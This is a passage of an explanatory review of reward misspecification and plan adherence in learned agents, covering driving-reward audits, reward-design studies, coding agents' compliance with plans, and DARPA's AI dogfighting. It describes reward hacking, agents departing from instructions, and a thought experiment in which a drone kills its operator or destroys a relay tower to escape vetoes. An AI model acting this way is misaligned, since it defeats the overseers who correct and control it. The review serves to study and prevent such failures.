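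Shen's agents also faced no consequences for exceeding a request limit in the simulated office apart from extra output, whereas a physical drone that enters N might collide with another aircraft and lose its reward for the mission. That risk could discourage violations, but only if the simulator includes other aircraft.

The certification method may be easier to apply to other systems than the percentages. Before training, a drone's designer could calculate an upper limit on the return of any simulated flight that follows the plan, then search for a flight that breaks the plan and exceeds that limit. Finding one would prove that the reward and the plan conflict. If the search found none, that would be weaker evidence that they agree, since it might have missed such a flight or the simulator might lack the conditions in which breaking the plan earns a higher return.

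## Audits of published reward functions and studies of their designers

A reader can sometimes show with simple arithmetic, without a simulator, that a published reward function favours a violation that leads to an outcome nobody wants. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the researchers for information the papers left out. They first posted the audit in 2021, so it covers practice up to about then.

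### Eight sanity checks

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 5 has a flaw. Checks 6 to 8 only give warnings.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not just for results, with no good argument that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards |
| 2. Preference order | People agree that one run is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way round | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
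| 3. Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 failed |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained agents keep doing something undesirable that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward omits an outcome that people care about | All 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until trained agents did well | All 8 groups that described their process |
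| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Both encourage reasonable driving habits, but the penalties also discourage a car from moving away from someone behaving erratically at the roadside. Eight of the papers studied in detail used shaping, and none separated the shaping terms from the true reward or relied on a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping.

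Some of the results depend on judgement. Knox and colleagues drew up their own list of what a driving reward should cover, including passenger experience, fuel, wear and effects on people outside the car. A shorter list would have produced fewer failures on check 5. The checks on preference order and indifference points depend much less on judgement.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To check whether reward functions ranked outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave a higher return to the trip that ended in a crash.

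A reward function can easily rank crashing above staying parked by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2, and staying parked earns 0. A penalty for each second of delay widens the gap, because it accumulates for the parked car over the whole run but stops for the crashed car at the crash.

Knox and colleagues used undiscounted returns, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. Discounting would probably not have fixed many of these rewards, because it shrinks the crash penalty more than the earlier rewards for progress.

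### Indifference points

Even a reward that ranks these two trips correctly may accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues add a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and ask how likely a safe arrival must be before the reward favours setting out. At the indifference point, p, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

p × (return for success) + (1 − p) × (return for a crash) = return for staying parked

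With returns of 10 for success, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, where p is the probability of success. This gives p = 5/6. Although the crash penalty is five times the reward for success, driving still scores at least as well as staying parked with up to one crash in six trips, a rate at which a human driver would lose their licence.

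Knox and colleagues convert the result into distance, counting each crash as half a trip:

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Here p / (1 − p) is 5, so if trips are 10 kilometres long, the reward favours driving as long as the car covers at least 55 kilometres per crash. To raise this threshold to a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the return for a crash to about −1 million.

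None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. The estimate multiplies that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, so it could be well off. But even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the estimate, so only a very large error would change the result. One of the nine comes from a paper on a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to road-safety standards.

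The indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. A reward with an indifference point of one crash in six trips still gives a higher return for one crash in a thousand, and a good learning algorithm may reach that lower rate. But the reward encourages setting out when the risk is too high. A survey drone trained on it would take off in a storm that gave it a 15% chance of crashing.

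### Crash penalties that stop learning

There is a practical case for lenient penalties. If an untrained car crashes on half its trips, then with the returns above, driving is worth −20 on average and parking is worth 0, so the car learns to stay parked and gets no practice at driving.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes cars that trained on a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and settled at speeds near zero. This is an extreme case because the reward gives no incentive to move. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues reward progress along a route but keep the crash penalty small so that, early in training, the agent does not lose reward overall by starting to drive.

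Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. If a crash returned −5, driving would be worth 2.5 on average for the untrained car, so it would keep practising. Once it crashed on only one trip in 100, the designer could restore the −50, and driving would still be worth 9.4. Jumping to −1,000 at that point would make driving worth −0.1, and the car would park again. The penalty therefore has to rise more slowly than the car's skill. They suggest this approach without testing it, but they seem right that the lenient penalty belongs in the training schedule and not in the definition of the task, because how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car can drive.

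### Driving rewards since the audit

No later review appears to have repeated the eight checks on newer rewards. The closest is *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024). Most of the rewards they reviewed added their terms together, with no weights or with weights set by hand, and nine papers left out comfort. They found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and they consider the eight checks impractical to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving. Many of the papers they cover predate the audit, so their review cannot show whether practice improved afterward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator and still lists safety guarantees among the open problems.

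Anyone can calculate indifference points for newer rewards that come with numbers. Three examples are not a representative sample, but they give little sign of improvement on this check:

- *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. If a crash ends the trip, driving beats parking at up to four crashes in seven trips. In fact the run continues after a crash, so a car that hits something once and then reaches its goal earns 0.25, which is more than it would earn by staying parked.
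- *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, driving beats parking at up to five vehicle crashes in seven trips. Any separate safety limit would make the trained car more cautious than this suggests.
- Jaeger and colleagues give up to 100 for completing the route and subtract 1 for a collision, which also ends the run. A crash halfway earns 49, so the reward favours driving over parking even if the car is certain to crash there.

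Low collision penalties can be deliberate. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each simulated driver's collision penalty at random so that the traffic is varied and includes some reckless drivers.

The reward in *CaRL* is also better than its result on this check suggests. A car that crashes halfway loses the reward for the rest of the route, so among cars that do drive, the reward strongly favours careful ones. The reward also avoids most shaping, and its total is finite. An older reward that Jaeger and colleagues tested gave cars credit at every step for keeping to the right speed, including a speed of zero at a red light. Some cars learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red. In the same simulator, *CaRL*'s simpler reward produced much better drivers than other reinforcement-learning methods did with more complex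 rewards.

### Tuning rewards by trial and error

All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. The designers would have noticed and fixed any spectacular loopholes, which probably explains why the audit found none. But a reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and settings that its designer used. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when it is used to tune shaping terms that are kept separate from the true reward, or when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

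Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether designers overfit their rewards in this way. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their latest reward. The experiments used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

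Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with one learning algorithm, then changed one setting and trained them again. They compared the two rankings of the rewards with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Ignoring ties, a reward that beat another at 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of beating it at 0.8. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11. Comparing four algorithms on 107 rewards gave values from −0.08 to 0.25.

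These scores add up performance over all of training, so a reward that produces the right policy slowly counts as a bad one. The rankings might agree better if they were based only on the final policies.

Other tasks may be less sensitive to the choice of reward weights. In simulations of human arm movements, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that varying the distance weight over three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, as long as the reward had no penalty for effort. With such a penalty, a weight that was too large could make the agent fail the task.

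### Thirty designers and a grid world

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same grid world. Most were PhD students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried about four rewards each.

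Booth and colleagues tested reward design in a tiny world where each reward had only four numbers to set. They computed the best policy for each final reward directly, so a bad result could not be due to poor training. The right behaviour followed from 83% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but from only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The usual cause was scoring each situation by itself. Most participants (83%) reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get 1, being both is worst and should get −1, and the other two situations belong somewhere in between. One participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking can earn this reward on every step, for a total of up to 60 over a run. If it walks to the food, it may get thirsty on the way and receive −1 per step until it is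 back at the water, so the best policy is to keep drinking forever.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over a run, and knowing this did not always prevent mistakes. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would keep collecting it at the water instead of looking for food, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

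Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards. They counted a participant as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one by a set margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence than the errors in the best policies, because each participant had several chances to fail the test and the result did not depend on which algorithm the participant had chosen.

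An hour in an unfamiliar grid world is not much like a real project, where a team may work on a reward for months and test it much more. But a real drone's reward has many more terms to balance, and its designers have no exact score to check the result against. The study is better evidence that people with training in the field often misjudge what a reward adds up to than it is for any particular error rate.

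### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A designer can catch some of these errors by comparing how a person and a reward rank whole runs. In the paper that proved when shaping preserves such rankings, Muslimani and colleagues turn this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs, or mixtures of runs with given probabilities. The reward ranks the same items by expected return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

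coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties.

Muslimani and colleagues use the returns from the earlier example (10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash) and add a risky drive that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

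| Rank | Reward | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success (10) | Success |
| 2 | Risky drive (4) | Parked |
| 3 | Parked (0) | Risky drive |
| 4 | Crash (−50) | Crash |

Four items make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, with no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

The one disagreement, over whether to accept a 10% chance of crashing, is the most important question in the example, but the coefficient gives it no more weight than the obvious preference for success over a crash. The coefficient also ignores the size of each difference. If the return for a crash were −1 instead of −50, the order and the score would stay the same, but driving would be acceptable under the new reward even if ten trips in eleven ended in a crash. Adding a drive that crashes half the time would expose the change, because its expected return is −20 under the first reward and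 4.5 under the second. The score therefore depends heavily on which runs are compared, and a designer who cares about rare accidents has to include gambles with small risks.

### Choosing and tuning rewards with the coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the Hungry Thirsty task. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when shown only the rewards, 93% when also given the coefficient, and 95% when given both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Muslimani and colleagues report the improvement as 41%. Average workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale, which they describe as a 1.5-fold reduction. Participants also tended to finish sooner, but the times exclude ranking the runs.

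The study's conditions favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, which also decided which reward was better, so the ranking contained no mistakes. The researchers also deliberately included rewards that differed in scale or scored single states, which people find hard to judge by eye. Three of the 11 participants chose the better reward every time without help.

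In a more realistic follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (January 2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights, along with the return of each run. The other five saw only the returns.

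Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the second group, and the first group reported 30% less workload. The difference in landing rates was barely statistically significant. The second group's 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible among five people only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked, the group's average would have roughly doubled.

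Participants who had the coefficient still did a lot of tuning, changing their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Their results were mediocre, since agents trained with the simulator's standard reward land on the pad every time. Muslimani, Du and colleagues then had software fit the weights to the 148 choices by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained with the fitted weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as good as the result for participants who had the coefficient, without the manual tuning.

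### Replacing trial and error

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a new process that begins with the designer listing objectives and repeatedly asking why each matters, so that "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both become "minimise cost". The designer then chooses a way to measure each basic objective. Finally, a person answers questions about hypothetical outcomes, such as whether saving two dollars is worth arriving five minutes later, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. These questions force people to compare whole trips instead of single steps.

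Shi and Knox have not tested the method on users, and it still requires judgement. Their driving example uses peak acceleration or jerk as a proxy for collisions, which would also penalise emergency braking that prevents a collision.

Other researchers still use trial and error but have language models do it. The model writes several rewards as code, software trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one using the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one run in which eight such rewards for a robot that presses a button led to success rates between 0% and 89%. The paper compares methods of this kind and finds that only 4 of 30 design choices clearly helped.

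Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots. Among 67 policies for a humanoid meant to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Judgments by two members of the research team are weak evidence of what counts as natural, but the researchers also wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned about as much, which shows that the benchmark's reward doesn't require walking.

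In another task, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so a human or language-model designer who judges rewards by watching the results also needs the force readings.

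## Observations of software agents and aircraft given a plan

Many working agents receive their plan as text. A programming agent's instructions may list the steps for fixing a bug, but nothing forces the agent to follow them, and its training may have taught it other habits. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined what such agents did with a plan in 21,120 runs. They used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run tests, with four language models. The tasks were real bug reports from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

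The standard plan has four phases: navigating to the relevant code, reproducing the bug with a new test, patching the code, and validating the patch with tests. Liu and colleagues compared this plan with no plan at all and with six variations. Two variations left out a phase, two added one, one moved reproduction after the patch, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

### Scoring a run against its plan

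Software labelled each action with its phase and then computed three scores:

- **Coverage** is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the run.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. Extra kinds of action lower it.

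The overall score is the cube root of the product of the coverage, order and fidelity scores. An agent that goes straight from navigation to a patch and then stops gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. An agent that completes all four phases but reproduces the bug before navigating gets 0.91 overall.

The labels are reliable, since two researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the software. But the labels cover only the kind of action the agent took, so a reproduction test still counts even if it fails to reproduce the bug.

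The score would also work poorly for the survey drone. Suppose its phases are photographing A, photographing B and landing, and entering zone N counts as an extra phase. A drone that skips photographing A scores 0.76, while one that completes the plan but flies through N scores 0.91, however long it stays there. An operator who needs to know whether the drone entered zone N should check that separately.

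### Skipped and reordered steps

All four models departed from the standard plan, in different ways:

| Model | Typical departure | Effect of removing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Followed the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests | Slightly fewer bugs fixed |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skipped reproduction, mainly on easier bugs, and also ran existing tests | Slightly fewer |
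| DeepSeek-V3 | Added almost nothing but often skipped phases or reproduced before navigating | Clearly fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Complied least, with similar omissions and changes of order | Far fewer |

Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. Some apparent compliance with a plan is therefore default behavior. When the plan moved reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug first.

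Compliance averaged 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro. The DeepSeek models in particular mostly repeated navigation and patching, and often never reached validation. This comparison used only 31 bugs, which Liu and colleagues chose because at least one model had fixed each of them under the standard plan. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores may not apply to newer ones.

### A poor plan did worse than none

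Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan was worse than no plan. The behaviour of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini suggests that models skip a useful step more often when a plan omits it, even if the plan doesn't forbid it. With no plan, both often reproduced the bug out of habit. With a plan that listed every phase except reproduction, they did so less consistently and fixed notably fewer bugs.

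The size of the effect varied by model. Leaving out validation badly hurt GPT-5 mini, which relies on tests to catch its own faulty patches, but barely affected DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly under both shortened plans, but much of this was because it wrote its commands in a format that SWE-agent could not execute. This happened in 349 runs under the plan without reproduction. Asking for a harmless summary at the end caused the same failure in 413 runs.

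Adding sensible steps to the plan did not reliably help. When the plan told agents to run the existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output led it to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug.

### Compliance and success

The results give several reasons to measure compliance and success separately. For example, GPT-5 mini complied more closely with the plan that left out reproduction (about 0.87) than with the standard plan (about 0.75), yet it fixed fewer bugs.

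Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success of all four models but clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. This seems to have kept agents on the repair task, for example by stopping them from exploring unrelated directories, even when the reminders did not change which phases the agents completed.

Runs that fixed the bug had significantly higher plan compliance for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The difference was too small to be meaningful for DeepSeek-V3, and for GPT-5 mini, runs that fixed the bug had slightly lower compliance. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it was also less likely to fix, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether compliance helped.

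Following the plan sometimes prevented success. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. After Liu and colleagues accounted for random variation between runs, 4 to 16 such bugs remained per model. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test for reproducing the bug, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues consider it a real possibility that the agent had also seen the fix in its training data.

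### Plans that agents write themselves

Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that each wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. On three of four benchmarks, which covered household tasks, websites and programming, the agents completed their declared steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. The agents were least likely to follow long plans. On a web benchmark, one model followed 32% of its four- and five-step plans but only 4% of those with more than ten steps.

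Oota and colleagues then used separate programs to enforce the plan's structure. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the programming tasks. Enforcement may not explain the whole gain. The approach that worked best on the household tasks tries several plans and keeps the most promising result, which helps even an agent that follows plans perfectly. The models were also poor at choosing the best type of plan for a task, which enforcement does not fix.

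### Instructions in real software projects

Unlike benchmarks, real projects do not give every agent the same tasks. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied 6,541 code changes that agents made in 268 projects whose developers had written standing instructions for the agents. Where they could, they generated a small program to check each instruction, and they had 2,053 instructions that they could test against at least one relevant change.

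Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the average. The agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. A developer who spot-checks a few rules could easily pick only ones the agent always follows. The split is partly due to small samples, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes and a quarter had only one, but it remained when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five relevant changes.

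In a manual review of 94 checking programs, only 71% tested the right thing. Some required an exact file name that the instruction had given only as an example, which makes compliance look too low. Many others passed a change by default when they found no evidence. Voria and colleagues had to leave out instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for common coding errors), because running it leaves no trace in the code.

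These field data cannot separate the effects of the instruction, the model and the project. They also do not show whether training had rewarded the violations, as it did in Shen's experiments.

### Simulated dogfights and the 500-foot rule

Aircraft provide fewer runs and much less detail than software agents. The best-documented case is Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 competition in which eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16s. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues, who helped to run the event, attribute Heron's success to aggressive and accurate forward gun attacks.

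The agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In training, human pilots are not normally allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or fly at each other head-on.

The simulator's reward helps to explain this. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it from the point of view of the team that came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was within a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

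(3,000 − d) / 2,500

This is 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The reward was based on total damage, so it was highest at 500 feet, the edge of the range that the training rule forbids. Below 500 feet the agent earned no further reward, but the formula did not penalise it for being there. An agent that flies in at full speed and breaks away late spends its last moments of firing where each second earns the most reward. Teams could add their own shaping terms, so the simulator's reward may only partly explain Heron's tactics.

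The agents had not yet learned the safety limits or the combat training rules, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), so they were not disobeying a plan. Their objective was incomplete, but this did little harm because a simulated collision hurts nobody. DeMay and colleagues point out that the agents had perfect information about both aircraft, which made precise close passes easier than they would be in a real jet.

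### From the simulator to the X-62A

The programme then added the missing rules. In 2021 Johns Hopkins APL, which built the simulator, was adding missiles and "safety considerations" to it. The programme later implemented training rules and safety protocols in the software that connects the agents to the test aircraft, and APL says its team monitored those rules in the software before a flight in May 2024. A Defense Department statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* describes new methods to "train and test" agents for compliance with collision avoidance, combat training rules and weapons engagement zones. None of these accounts specifies which rules became reward terms, which became hard constraints and which the team only monitored.

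The test aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023) reports that agents from four developers flew it in the first tests, with a safety pilot on board. In September 2023 it flew against a human-piloted F-16, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such tests. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), gives these figures:

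- The programme made 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.
- The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.
- The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights.

At least some of the policies were learned. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the agent that flew the Air Force Secretary in May 2024 used reinforcement learning and descended directly from Heron's agent.

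The closest thing to an adherence rate is DARPA's statement, reported in FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, that the AI did not violate the training rules during the test campaign. That is encouraging, but the statement doesn't include a list of the rules or the number of engagements. The rules evidently allowed some head-on passes, since the tests included nose-to-nose engagements. Even if the 21 flights were independent trials of one agent, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 13% of flights. But the pilots switched between agents and the team kept changing the software, so the flights do not give a rate for any one policy. Officials also declined to reveal how often the agents won, so outsiders cannot compare adherence with performance.

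The X-62A has also flown with a hard constraint and a human pilot instead of a learned policy. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a safety filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when the aircraft nears a limit. The filter passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including attempts by the pilot to break the limits. The tests show that the filter can restrain a determined pilot, but they don't show how a learned policy would behave with the filter in place.

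Real missions would be harder than the X-62A's tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

### A Navy mission plan and a Swedish strike

On 10 September 2026, the US Navy flew an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone standing in for future aircraft, to demonstrate the link between a human mission plan and an autonomous aircraft. Ryan reported in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (2026) that human planners set out the aircraft's roles, timing, authorities and limitations in the Navy's existing planning software. A new system then translated the plan into a form the aircraft could execute. The test also included the flight and a review of the results.

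Ryan mentions neither a learned policy nor an adherence rate. The demonstration shows that the Navy can pass a plan from its planners to an aircraft without rewriting it by hand. Measuring an adherence rate would require many flights, each checked against the original plan, because an aircraft can follow a mistranslated plan perfectly.

A Swedish test in January 2026 left more of the decision to the drone. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a small BAE Systems drone searched within a human-drawn map, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People set the limits and started the mission, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

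The onboard AI detected, identified and ranked the targets, but TechRadar does not report whether the drone had learned how to fly or how to rank them. It gives no adherence rate, and one successful strike is not enough to estimate one. The map covers only part of the operator's intent. A drone could stay inside the boundary and still bomb the wrong vehicle, so a test of adherence would need decoys and vehicles it must not attack, as well as a boundary.

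### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a military drone and its reward describes a simulation that never happened. In 2023, reports spread of a US Air Force colonel's account of a simulated drone killing its operator. The Air Force denied running the simulation and called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment", as Demarest reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

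In the story, a drone earns reward for destroying missile sites, but a human operator can veto each strike. The drone kills the operator to stop the vetoes. When the designers add a penalty for killing the operator, it destroys the communication tower instead.

Suppose there are ten sites worth 1 point each and the operator vetoes four. A drone that obeys earns 6 points. If the software treats the absence of a veto as permission, a drone that stops the vetoes earns 10. With a penalty of 5 for killing the operator, a drone that does so earns only 5, less than by obeying. But destroying the tower that relays the vetoes still earns 10. The designer could keep adding penalties, but each would cover only one way of stopping the vetoes.

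A better design would reward only strikes that the operator has approved and treat silence as refusal. A lock on the weapon could enforce the second rule as a hard constraint. Killing the operator or cutting the link would then end the drone's chance of further reward. The drone could still gain by misleading the operator into approving a strike.

The thought experiment is a fair illustration of an incomplete objective, but it provides no evidence of how often agents behave this way, because nobody trained or ran an agent. Even with this reward, an agent could learn the attack only if its simulator let it strike the operator or the tower and it tried doing so during training. The story still circulates as an experimental result. *Reward Machines and Norms* (Alechina and Logan, 2025), a tutorial on reward machines, presents it as something a drone learned "in simulation", citing a newspaper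 report from the day the Air Force issued its denial.

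## Tests and monitors for adherence

The drone in the colonel's story never flew, even in a simulator. Designers can look for similar faults in the plan and the reward before training, in test flights after training, and in data received during the mission. Faults found before training can be fixed without retraining a policy or repairing a drone, but these early checks cover only documents and models.

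### Conflicts and gaps in the plan

*CROME* (Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2020) describes software that checks a robot's mission before anyone builds a controller for it. The designer writes each requirement as a goal with an objective and a context, which states when the goal applies. Objectives can come from a catalogue of 22 patterns, such as visiting places in a strict order. The software turns each goal into the formula □(context → objective), which becomes the guarantee of a contract whose assumptions describe the robot's surroundings. The patterns help because correct formulas can be long and hard to get right by hand. For example, patrolling three places in strict order takes eight clauses.

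Suppose the survey drone can photograph site A only from inside zone N. No flight can then satisfy both ◇photoA and □¬inN. A check for whether any behaviour satisfies the contract could miss this conflict, because a contract counts as satisfied whenever its assumptions fail. The software therefore also checks whether the assumptions and guarantees can hold on the same run. Here they can't, and the designer finds out before training starts.

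A plan without contradictions may still depend on conditions the drone does not control. If the drone can photograph A only in clear air, some flights satisfy ◇photoA, so the plan has no conflict. But no controller can guarantee the photograph, because the smoke may never clear. A plan is realizable if some controller satisfies it whatever the uncontrolled variables do. CROME tests this by trying to construct such a controller. The attempt fails for ◇photoA, which shows that the contract needs an assumption about the air.

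The software can also help expose gaps. It forms every combination of contexts, discards the impossible ones, and groups the goals that apply in each of the rest. Suppose the drone's designer has written "photograph A, then B" for clear air, "report the smoke" for smoke, and the zone and battery rules for all conditions. The smoke scenario contains a report and two safety rules but no search, so a designer who reads it should notice that the drone has no instructions for finding people. This only works if someone has already mentioned smoke. The houses near site B would not appear in any scenario, because no goal refers to them.

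*Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Mallozzi, 2021) reports a case study in which a simulated robot in an urgent-care clinic had to patrol, welcome patients, fetch medicine and recharge. CROME split the mission into five scenarios and found a controller for each in 25 seconds to 16 minutes. When given the whole mission, it ran out of memory before reaching a verdict. Finding separate controllers for day and night does not prove that the robot can switch between them if night falls while it is carrying medicine. *Correct–by–Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (Mallozzi, Piterman and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to missions whose context changes along the way.

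*Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute an approximation of a mission that the available components can carry out when they cannot carry out the original. For a drone with an ordinary camera in smoke, for example, the operator would still have to judge whether the approximation serves the intent.

### Errors in the reward

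*MoVEMo* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) applies similar tools to the reward. The designer draws the reward as a set of state machines, one or more for each goal, and lists the properties it should have. A model checker, which explores every state that a model can reach, then tests each property and gives a counterexample for any that fails. Once all the properties hold, software translates the state machines into a monitor that issues the reward during training.

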